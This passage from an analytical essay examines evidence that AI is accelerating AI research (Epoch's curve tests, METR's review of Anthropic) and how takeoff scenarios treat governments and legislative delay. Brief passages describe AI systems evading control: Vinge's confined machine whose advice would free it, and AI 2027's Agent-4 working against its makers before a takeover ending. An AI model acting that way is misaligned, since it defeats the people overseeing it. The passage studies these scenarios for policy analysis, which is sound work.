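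The difficulty is worse for intelligence in general. Researchers disagree about whether it means the ability to do many tasks or the ability to learn them from little data. Even if they agreed on how to rank all AI systems, they would still need a way to assign numbers to the ranks. Without one, "10 per cent more intelligent" has no definite meaning, and Chalmers's thesis could be true on one scale and false on another.

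Chalmers suggests avoiding this problem by replacing intelligence with any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as skill at designing AI systems, and then asking whether the abilities people care about rise along with it. Ord notes that changing from a measure to its logarithm can change whether growth counts as super-exponential, but not whether there is a finite-time singularity, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite at the same time.

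It is still unclear whether improving the ability that drives the loop would also improve AI's other abilities. Much recent progress has come from training on problems where a computer can check the answer. Ord warns that performance may level off on other problems, so software efficiency could rise without limit while AI stayed worse than people at some intellectual tasks. A government that tracked only efficiency might overestimate what the systems could do.

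### Delays, chips and diverted labour

Chalmers concluded that the main obstacles to a singularity were likely to be motivation rather than capacity, which leaves room for policy. A state could, for example, lengthen the generation time by requiring a minimum interval before a new system may work on its successor. In the delay model of Li and colleagues, lengthening the wait from three months to 12 would increase the doubling time of the logarithm of A from about six months to 25. To enforce the rule, the state would need to know how long each round takes, which Ord wants developers to report.

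Limiting research compute is the other obvious way to slow the loop, but its effect depends on the disputed elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour. In the λ and β model, the software loop keeps running under a freeze on chips. But if labour cannot replace experiments, a freeze would stop the acceleration, however many AI researchers there were.

A state could also require companies to move AI labour from capability research to other work, such as safety. Li and colleagues calculate that diverting a fixed share only postpones the singularity. To produce exponential growth instead, the share would have to rise with capability, reaching 47 per cent when capability is ten times its present level and 85 per cent at a thousand times. Even that might not keep the systems under control. In one of their examples, almost all AI labour ends up working on oversight, yet oversight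 keeps falling further behind capability because progress in oversight gets harder more quickly.

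## What measurements show about acceleration

By 2026, AI systems were doing part of the work of AI research, so people could look for the feedback loop in data. If the loop were operating, AI would do a growing share of the research, and progress would speed up by more than extra money and chips could explain. The acceleration would also have to continue, whereas a new training method might double the rate of progress only once. The growth rate doubles repeatedly on both hyperbolic and double exponential curves, but each doubling takes half as long as the last on a hyperbolic curve and the same time on a double exponential. The best data from 2026 show roughly one doubling of the growth rate, which is compatible with a one-time jump and with either curve.

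### Epoch's test of eight curves

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) compares steady and accelerating curves on four measures. The first is Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. The second is the time horizon calculated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on this measure already means exponential growth. The other two measures are an index of mathematics tests and one based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning problems that models solve by writing code.

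The eight candidate curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola. Epoch fitted each one to the early data and checked its predictions against later models, then added the next data point and repeated the process. The main criterion was the average error over the following six months, and a very flexible curve can do badly on it despite fitting past data closely.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, gave the best predictions overall, better than the hyperbola. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as older models. On each measure, several other accelerating curves also performed well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

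A steeper straight line resembles Hanson's steps more than a self-reinforcing loop, because progress speeds up once and then continues at the new rate. Epoch connects the change with reasoning models, although developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer in the same few months.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no external tools, and developers had not focused on training models for this setting. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change in trend reliably. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Even there, test results can overstate how useful models are. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written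 solutions that passed a standard programming benchmark.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Public benchmarks cannot show why progress sped up. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit's staff examined the company from the inside between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, code output and spending on AI agents, but withheld a small number of items as too sensitive. The staff also conducted about 15 interviews. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to their models, as KSL noted in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

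METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

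Part of this result depends on models the public cannot use. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) attributes the difference to data from newer, unreleased models. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) identifies three of them, whose training runs finished between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts METR's estimate but concedes that the data from public models alone could also be read as a jump at one model, Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change in pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (Forecasting AI Futures) measures that jump. Because the series covers only a year, one such jump can account for much of an apparent trend.

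METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80 per cent, although other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace had doubled and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would have improved at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. That would mean AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

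Outsiders cannot fully check that attribution. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that explaining the speedup in detail "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

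### From faster coding to faster progress

The companies' own figures for individual workers are much larger. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little thought into their answers and because individual gains do not translate directly into faster progress for the company.

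Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since the count ignores quality. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026), argued that the increase still implied coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the usual economic formula applies, output rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the output. The calculation assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one.

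An increase in output per researcher doesn't speed up AI progress by the same amount. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an outside estimate that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, and algorithmic progress also needs compute for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall AI progress, with larger training runs and more data providing the rest.

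| What sped up | Factor | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff members' own estimates of their output | About 12 | Anthropic staff, in informal polls |
| Lines of code per engineer | 8 | Anthropic |
| A researcher's output, inferred from code | More than 2 | Kwa |
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 | METR, from Anthropic's data |
| Overall AI progress, outside estimate | 1.15 to 1.2 | *My picture of the present in AI* |

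The rows measure different things over different periods, so their figures can differ without contradicting one another. The bottom two rows matter most for the feedback loop.

OpenAI has also published data on research automation. According to Noahpinion, the writer Ramez Naam interprets the data as showing that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, and Theo Jaffee adds that it cannot yet fully automate even the smaller tasks. OpenAI claims strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Extrapolations also vary widely. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's automation data and found it plausible that the company's research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2027, whereas a simple model Kwa published in February 2026 predicted 99 per cent automation in about 2032.

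### What the company's risk reports missed

Anthropic publishes risk reports that cover automated research, and METR has reviewed two of them. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. In its argument, Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

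In August, Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR found that this public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Shortly before the review appeared, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. A government that relied on the August report would have had a less accurate picture than METR did.

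### Compute and other explanations

METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out spending as a cause. The blog Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, points out that AI companies also use vast amounts of compute to run finished models, which write code, design experiments and produce training data. A company can therefore run more of these models by renting more chips, without improving its software. Progress could then speed up for as long as spending did, even if the software loop was too weak to accelerate by itself.

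Hyperdimensional also distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, from strong recursion, in which it plans and carries out the development of its own successor. Iron tools and railways are examples of weak recursion. The blog finds ample evidence of weak recursion in AI and almost none of strong recursion, since people still choose the goals and specify most of the tasks. That human role matters for control, but it doesn't rule out hyperbolic growth, which can begin before AI does all of the research.

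Combining data from several companies can also create a false appearance of acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026. Growth in the total accelerated largely because Anthropic, growing about tenfold a year, became a larger part of it, while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. Similarly, an index of the best available model can start rising faster when a company that improves quickly overtakes one that improves slowly, even if neither has accelerated. METR avoided this problem by studying only Anthropic, but it warned that the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later change.

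The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI lists an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 134.3 on its index, with a range from 129.9 to 138.7. That 8.8-point range is wider than the 7-point improvement in the best non-reasoning models between May 2024 and February 2025. More data may not help much if the tests stop distinguishing between models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

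Counting discoveries would avoid some of the problems with benchmarks. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR have looked at public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. But a higher count could reflect more people searching or easier targets, so it too would need to be compared with the effort spent.

### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

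Naam argued in September 2026 that an intelligence explosion was not imminent. He relied on his reading of OpenAI's data and also argued that each gain in AI's ability would speed up research by less than the last, that faster progress would need exponentially more money and compute, and that no acceleration had yet appeared. METR's later evidence weakens the last reason, at least for Anthropic. The other three do not depend on whether progress has accelerated, because its pace can double under a feedback loop that later fades.

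In their METR summary of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Parker Whitfill and Cunningham separate acceleration caused by AI from acceleration that feedback can sustain. In the λ and β model, if AI assistance doubles research effort once and nothing else changes, efficiency immediately grows 2^λ times as fast. But new ideas keep getting harder to find, and growth is back to its old rate by the time efficiency has doubled r times. With r = 1.2, the speedup is gone once software is about 2.3 times as efficient. Progress stays fast only if better AI supplies another doubling of effort by then. When AI does all the research, this is the familiar condition that r must exceed 1.

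According to Noahpinion, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but show that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. Their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Rising costs are evidence of difficulty, but they don't show that r is below 1, because growth still explodes if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty does, as it did in one of Eth and Davidson's examples. Estimating r would also require knowing how much research AI adds with each improvement.

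The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects that number to be large. He compares AI research with mathematics, where models improved rapidly by practising on problems with checkable answers. He estimates that automated researchers would each do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, since they think roughly ten times as fast and never stop. Naam has argued that large groups of AI agents are less effective than many people believe, which corresponds to a low λ in the model. Patel's comparison with mathematics is weakest where testing an idea requires a large training run, because faster thinking doesn't increase the supply of chips. METR found no sign that compute or data would prevent further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident in this assessment and had revised it several times as new information arrived.

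Researchers disagree along similar lines. In interviews in August and September 2025, 20 of 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might happen, and the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. Seventeen expected developers or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. A year later, METR was measuring acceleration partly from models that Anthropic had not released.

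## Takeoff scenarios and the part they give to governments

Measurements up to late 2026 do not establish the shape of the growth curve. People who want to know what would happen to government have therefore turned to scenarios of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI that is far more capable. Even scenarios that read like essays or fiction contain growth models, because their writers have to assume what drives the growth and how fast it happens. The writers then have to decide who can still act and what happens to the state.

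### Vinge and Kurzweil

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the human era might end within a month or two of its arrival, or even a day or two, and that the event might surprise the researchers who caused it.

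Vinge's essay presents governments mainly as unable to prevent the singularity. He argues that every advance in automation brings economic and military advantages, so anyone who bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He believed this would hold even if every government understood and feared the danger. But his argument applies only to a ban by one country while others carry on. If all the major states could check and enforce a ban, there might be no rival to get ahead. Vinge could not have known that the largest AI systems would depend on data centres that are hard to hide, which may make such a ban easier to check.

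Vinge also doubted that people could confine such a machine. If it thought a million times as fast as its keepers, one minute for them would be nearly two years for the machine, enough time to devise helpful advice that would also set it free. Yet he thought people would have some influence over the starting conditions, like someone who sets off an avalanche. This is hard to reconcile with his view that prediction fails beyond the singularity, since steering requires some foresight.

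Vinge hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building AI, but he ended up unsure. One of his reviewers warned that amplification could create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge noted that software for running meetings, if used in politics, would strengthen whoever made the rules.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is more hopeful about this route. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he dated the singularity to 2045 and expected people to merge with their technology. Sandberg sets out the equations behind his forecast. Knowledge, W, speeds up technology, and technology adds to knowledge, which by itself gives exponential growth. Kurzweil then assumes that computing resources also grow exponentially, which leads to

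dW/dt = ae^(ct)W

Here a is the initial growth rate of knowledge and c is the rate at which that growth rate rises. The solution is a double exponential, W = W₀ exp[(a/c)(e^(ct) − 1)]. If knowledge grew by 3 per cent a year at first and the rate doubled every decade, knowledge would be growing at 96 per cent a year after 50 years and would be about 670,000 times its initial level.

Sandberg asks why computing resources should grow at a fixed rate when knowledge presumably helps to produce them. Any such feedback would make the curve reach infinity in finite time. Kurzweil considered infinite information too unlikely and argued for a weaker feedback. Doubling the number of people on a network adds only a little to its value for each of them, so the total value of a network of n people is n log n, which again gives a double exponential.

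Kurzweil's historical evidence is disputed. He used a list of evolutionary turning points collected by Theodore Modis to conclude that the rate of major shifts doubles every decade. Modis, who had fitted an S-shaped curve to the same list and placed the present about halfway along it, objected to Kurzweil's method.

In Kurzweil's account, nobody in particular controls the process. When one technology reaches its limits, another takes over, and the equations contain no term for government. If people did merge with their machines, the state would have to decide who received the improvements and whether people who refused them kept equal rights, although it would not face a separate machine population.

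### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) replaces the historical law with a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = effort / difficulty

Bostrom calls effort "optimisation power" and difficulty "recalcitrance". Effort is the skilled work that goes into improving the system. People supply it at first, but beyond a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, most of it comes from the system itself. Effort then rises with the system's intelligence, and growth accelerates unless difficulty rises fast enough to prevent it.

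If effort is proportional to intelligence and difficulty is constant, growth is exponential. A finite-time singularity requires difficulty to fall. This is consistent with the λ and β model, in which growth can explode while ideas get harder to find, because Bostrom measures difficulty per unit of intelligence instead of per percentage gain. When difficulty per unit is constant, each percentage gain takes more effort as the system improves, which corresponds to β = 1 in the λ and β model.

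The ratio cannot be used to predict anything until someone measures effort and difficulty separately, because any observed speed fits some pair of values. Bostrom's distinction between three takeoff speeds is more useful to a government.

| Takeoff | Duration | What institutions could do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try policies one after another, train experts, respond to public campaigns |
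| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing laws and agencies, with little time to create new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Rely on preparations already in place |

Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was unlikely. A fast one would make it more likely that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all others. The two best-known recent scenarios both describe a moderate takeoff, so their outcomes depend heavily on the institutions that exist when it begins.

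### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he describes a takeoff driven by automated AI research. He expects AI systems equivalent to perhaps 100 million human researchers, soon working at 100 times human speed, to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

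Aschenbrenner accepts that a shortage of chips for experiments would slow research, so he assumes that a millionfold increase in research effort would make progress only ten times as fast. This corresponds to a λ of one-sixth in the λ and β model. Most of the speedup comes from the large initial jump in labour, although he also thinks the evidence favours continued acceleration.

*IV. The Project* predicts that the American government will take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028, followed by an intelligence explosion in 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030. In this scenario, the leading companies merge more or less voluntarily, Congress provides trillions of dollars, and the core researchers move to a secure site. The companies could remain private and work as defence contractors, as Boeing does.

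Aschenbrenner gives two main reasons for state control of advanced AI. He thinks only a state can protect the systems from foreign spies, and he does not want a chief executive to command what would amount to the most powerful military weapon. He trusts constitutional checks that have lasted for centuries more than the special governance structures of AI companies, which "collapsed the first time they were tested". The state therefore becomes far more powerful in his scenario. During the Second World War, neither the vice president nor Congress as a whole knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner wants Congress to have a role this time and suggests Senate confirmation for key officials.

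He expects the government to act late and then all at once. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, but the full-scale effort to build it began only in December 1941. That delay of more than two years is longer than a one-year takeoff would last.

The U.S. government might be able to centralise AGI development without nationalising the companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services and compel companies to accept defence contracts. If the state took up most of the available computing power, private companies could no longer train leading models. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

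Such a project would probably speed up the takeoff it was meant to manage. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that pooling computing power in one organisation would alone bring forward the growth of training runs by about a year. With enough investment, training runs could reach a scale by the end of 2027 that is otherwise expected around 2030. As a share of national income, the yearly cost would be lower than NASA's during the Apollo programme.

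*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* objects that armies also depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computers, yet it is mostly private companies that developed these and produce them, with the government as a customer. Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence is more like nuclear weapons. But bombs need scarce materials that states can control, as Dubach (2026) points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, whereas anyone who steals an AI model's files can copy them without limit.

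Dubach also checked the forecasts against events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the technical forecasts he examined had come true or were on course, including the shortage of electric power and the arrival of models that use more computation before answering. Most of the political forecasts had not come true, as the companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the US government had loosened its controls on chip exports. The Defense Department had signed contracts with AI companies, but only as a customer. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, so this assessment may change.

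### AI 2027 and one committee's choice

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a similar story month by month about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The table follows the less disastrous of its two endings. The middle column shows the factor by which AI speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic research.

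| Date in the story | Speed of research | What the American government does |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 2 | Slowly expands its defence contracts with OpenBrain |
| Early 2027 | 3 | Considers nationalisation, but settles for tighter security |
| August 2027 | 25 | Plans for seizing rivals' data centres, attacking Chinese ones and negotiating a treaty |
| October 2027 | 50 | Joins a committee overseeing OpenBrain |
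| November 2027 | 20 | Closes rival projects and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain |
| February 2028 | 200 | Tries to defeat China instead of making a deal |

In October, a whistleblower reveals evidence that OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, is working against its makers. The White House and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee, which votes 6–4 to slow down. Research then slows because the company replaces Agent-4 with a safer but weaker system. In the other ending, the race continues, and by mid-2030 AI has killed everyone.

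In *AI 2027*, Congress issues subpoenas and sends payments to displaced workers, but a committee of company and government representatives makes the decision that separates the two endings. A contract, not a law, established the committee, and its vote would have gone the other way if two members had changed sides. In the slowdown ending, between ten and twenty executives and officials, including the president, must approve any change to the principles that the AI systems follow. Rodriguez and Cox describe the two endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. On that reading, voters lose control of their government even in the better ending.

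The committee could slow down partly because, in the story, OpenBrain had a lead of three to nine months over its American rivals. In the same group's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong competitors only a month behind. In that case, a committee in charge of one company would gain very little time by slowing down alone.

Kokotajlo and colleagues had called 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were always later. At the end of 2025, they moved their forecast for AI that could code autonomously to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034, as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported. They have revised their dates again since. In February 2026, the lead authors, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, graded the story's predictions for 2025 and found that progress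 on the measurable ones was at about 65 per cent of the expected pace. If that pace had held, superintelligence would arrive around the spring of 2029, instead of December 2027 as in the race ending.

The feedback loop may be closer to schedule. In the story, AI doubles the speed of algorithmic research by about the end of 2026. Since algorithms account for about half of all AI progress in the story, overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. METR's assessment of Anthropic implied a factor of about 1.7 in October 2026, while an outside estimate for AI in general was 1.15 to 1.2. These figures don't test the political part of the story, most of which takes place in 2027 and later.

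### Detail and probability

Each event added to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable. If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11 per cent.

People often judge a detailed scenario more likely than a single event within it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland was together with a suspension of relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although their scenario could not happen without a suspension.

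Kokotajlo and colleagues present their scenario as one of many possible futures. They think progress from AI that can do most of a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses people at everything could be about five times faster or slower than they describe. They defend the detail because it forced them to face questions that a general forecast would have let them avoid. This justifies writing scenarios, but not believing any particular one. The exact story is unlikely, but its general outcome need not be, since many other sequences of events could lead there. A government could use the scenario as an exercise, for example to find out who has the legal power to order a pause.

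### The charge of determinism

Critics often accuse singularity theories of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt. Sandberg replies that a large-scale trend can be stable even when small-scale decisions are free and unpredictable. Population models, for example, leave out each couple's decision about having children, but they aren't called biologically determinist for that.

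This reply shows that the models are compatible with free choice, but not that anyone can change the trend. A couple can freely decide to have no children, and world population will follow the same curve as before. Similarly, if an engineer resigns, the company will hire another, and if a company slows down, it can lose its customers to a rival. Trends can stay stable because many separate decisions offset one another. World population did leave its hyperbolic path, but largely through millions of family decisions rather than by anyone's design. To change a trend deliberately, people must coordinate many of these decisions or control something that all of them depend on.

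The charge of determinism fits Kurzweil best, since in his account new technologies sustain exponential growth regardless of what anyone decides. Vinge attributes the pressure to competition, and that pressure would weaken if rivals could trust an agreement. Aschenbrenner calls the government project inevitable, but he leaves open when it will start, which allies will join and whether it will be competent. In *AI 2027*, a few people change the outcome because they control a company with a fifth of the world's AI computing power. But their vote does not stop China, and research is faster than ever within four months.

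Kokotajlo's team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a verified deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team recommends a deal among all the major powers. The team clearly doesn't believe that technology determines when superintelligence will arrive, but a plan cannot show that rival states would follow it.

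In Bostrom's ratio, a deal of this kind would reduce effort, which depends on money, staff and chips that governments can restrict. Governments have much less influence over difficulty. Reducing effort works best before the crossover, while people still supply most of it. After that, a government would have to limit the computing power that the AI researchers run on.

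## How much time each growth path leaves for political decisions

A committee of ten, like the one in *AI 2027*, can decide in an afternoon. A legislature usually needs months or years, and much of that delay is deliberate. Officials gather evidence that a problem exists and that a rule would help. Debate lets people who would lose from the rule object, and a vote shows whether a majority still wants it. Courts then hear appeals from people who say officials wronged them, and voters can remove the government if the rule turns out badly. Elections are the slowest of these checks because voters need to see a rule's results before they can judge it.

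The framers of the US Constitution valued slowness in a legislature. Alexander Hamilton wrote in the *Federalist* that in the legislature, "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit." Two chambers and a presidential veto slow ordinary laws, and amending the Constitution takes longer still. An amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, so as few as 13 of the 99 state legislative chambers can block one.

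### Why speed favours presidents over parliaments

In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), the political scientist William Scheuerman argues that the faster the economy and technology change, the sooner a constitution goes out of date, because its writers had to guess what later generations would face. Of the ways to update it, formal amendment allows the most public debate but takes the longest. When supporters of the New Deal proposed an amendment to secure the welfare state, President Roosevelt replied that the country could no longer afford "the luxury of twenty-year lags".

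Faster institutions therefore take over the work of updating the constitution. Courts can give old clauses new meanings, though this leaves large changes to judges. Presidents can act even faster. Hamilton wanted a single president because one person can act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch", and in a crisis a president can claim that there is no time for debate. Scheuerman lists France in 1958, Russia in 1993 and Argentina in 1994 as cases where the executive drove constitutional change. His later book, *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time*, extends the argument to the separation of powers, arguing that a fast society favours the executive, which is built for quick action, over the legislature and the courts, which are built for deliberation.

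A legislature could try to keep up by making its rules easier to change, but rules changed quickly soon go out of date. Many American state constitutions were easy to amend, and Scheuerman notes that they filled up with detailed clauses on railways and commerce, many of which soon became obsolete.

In *Social Acceleration* (2003), the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa sets out a broader theory of a "desynchronized" society, whose parts move at different speeds. Democratic politics then stops steering technology and the economy and only reacts to them. Bart Zantvoort explains in an essay on Rosa's work that Rosa sees only two ways out. Either people find a way to escape acceleration, or an ecological or political catastrophe forces society to slow down. Rosa does not think people could simply choose a slower life. In an interview (Torres and Rosa, 2021), he said that modern capitalist societies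 need growth and innovation every year to maintain their institutions.

These theories predict the direction in which power moves, but not how fast. Kees van Kersbergen, a political scientist at Aarhus University, writes in his *SLOMODEMO* research proposal that acceleration theory "lacks causal and empirical precision". Wars and party politics have also strengthened presidents, and nobody has separated their effect from that of speed. The evidence comes from economies that grew by a few per cent a year. Much faster growth would probably shift power further, but no country has experienced it.

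### The pacing problem

Lawyers call the gap between fast-changing technology and slow-changing law the pacing problem. For example, the European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and lawmakers were still negotiating it when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The final Act, which came into force in August 2024, contains duties for general-purpose AI models that the proposal lacked.

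One remedy is to write laws in more general terms. A 2026 article in the National Law Review argues that technical rules soon fall behind a technology that improves itself. It recommends that regulators ban certain outcomes, such as an AI system entering other computers without permission, and let companies decide how to prevent them. Such a rule should last longer than one that names a particular model size or test.

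Laws written in general terms still have to be interpreted. Scheuerman points out that constitutional phrases such as "cruel and unusual punishment" can stay the same for centuries, but someone has to keep deciding what they cover, and beyond some point a new interpretation amounts to a new rule. A broadly worded AI law would likewise leave many of the important choices to regulators and judges.

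*Governance In The Time Of The Technological Singularity* (Allenby, 2021) treats the singularity as a scenario to think through rather than a prediction. Allenby regards governments, companies and cultures as information-processing systems that developed when the amount of information grew slowly and that break down when it grows exponentially. Overloaded citizens also rely less on slow reasoning and more on quick judgements and group loyalty. Allenby argues that even free speech now depends less on the US Constitution, which restrains the government, than on the terms of service of private platforms.

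Allenby then lists signs that a singularity might be starting, including self-reinforcing technological change, failing institutions and policies based on fantasy, and finds that all of them are already present. But he gives no thresholds for these signs, and a war or a long economic crisis could produce most of them, so the list is poor evidence that a singularity has begun. His claim that change could overwhelm most institutions without a classic singularity is more persuasive. Whether it does depends on how fast technology changes compared with how fast institutions can respond.

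### An 18-month law on different growth paths

Suppose a law takes 18 months from the first hearing to coming into force, and legislators design it for AI as it is at the start. The table shows how far AI advances in that time. On the hyperbolic path, given by the basic growth equation with p = 2, capability doubles each time the time left before the singularity halves.

| Growth path | Doublings in 18 months | Capability at the end (start = 1) |
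|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Hyperbola, work starts 48 months before the singularity | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Hyperbola, work starts 24 months before | 2 | 4 |
| Hyperbola, work starts 19.2 months before | 4 | 16 |
| Doubling every month | 18 | About 262,000 |

These examples are illustrations, not forecasts, and a doubling of capability does not necessarily double the harm. Suppose a law takes 18 months to come into force. If work on it starts with 24 months left, it takes effect with six months left, after the remaining time has halved twice. If work starts with less than 18 months left, the law is not ready in time.

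With 48 months left, the hyperbolic path looks safer, because a law begun then ends up less out of date than it would if capability doubled every year. The same is true of any law begun more than about 28 months before the singularity. A legislature could easily conclude from its first law that its procedures were fast enough. If it began a revision as soon as that law came into force, AI capability would double 1.3 times before the revision was ready. A third law, begun as soon as the revision was finished, would still be six months from completion at the singularity.

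Growth with a doubling time of one month never reaches a singularity, but it still leaves the law far behind. So a legislature may not benefit much if doubling times stop falling, for example because each new model takes time to train. The benefit depends on how short doubling times have become by then.

A government can change how long a law takes and when work on it begins. Starting earlier helps on the hyperbolic path, where an 18-month law spans two doublings if work begins 24 months before the singularity and four if it begins 19.2 months before. On an exponential path, the law falls equally far behind whenever work begins, so only a faster procedure helps. With monthly doubling, a law would have to be ready within six weeks to be no more out of date than an 18-month law under yearly doubling. On the hyperbolic path, the same standard allows 15.5 months if work begins 24 months before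 the singularity, but less than four if it begins six months before.

### A century of progress in a decade

AI might also speed up technology in general, which would give governments many more issues to decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, starting soon after AI systems together match the research ability of all human scientists.

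They use the λ and β equation, with A now standing for technology in the whole economy and L for all research effort. They set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, based on Bloom and colleagues' research on ideas getting harder to find. Research effort has grown by about 4 per cent a year, which in this model improves technology by 1.25 per cent a year. To fit a century of technological progress into a decade, technology would have to improve ten times as fast, by 12.5 per cent a year.

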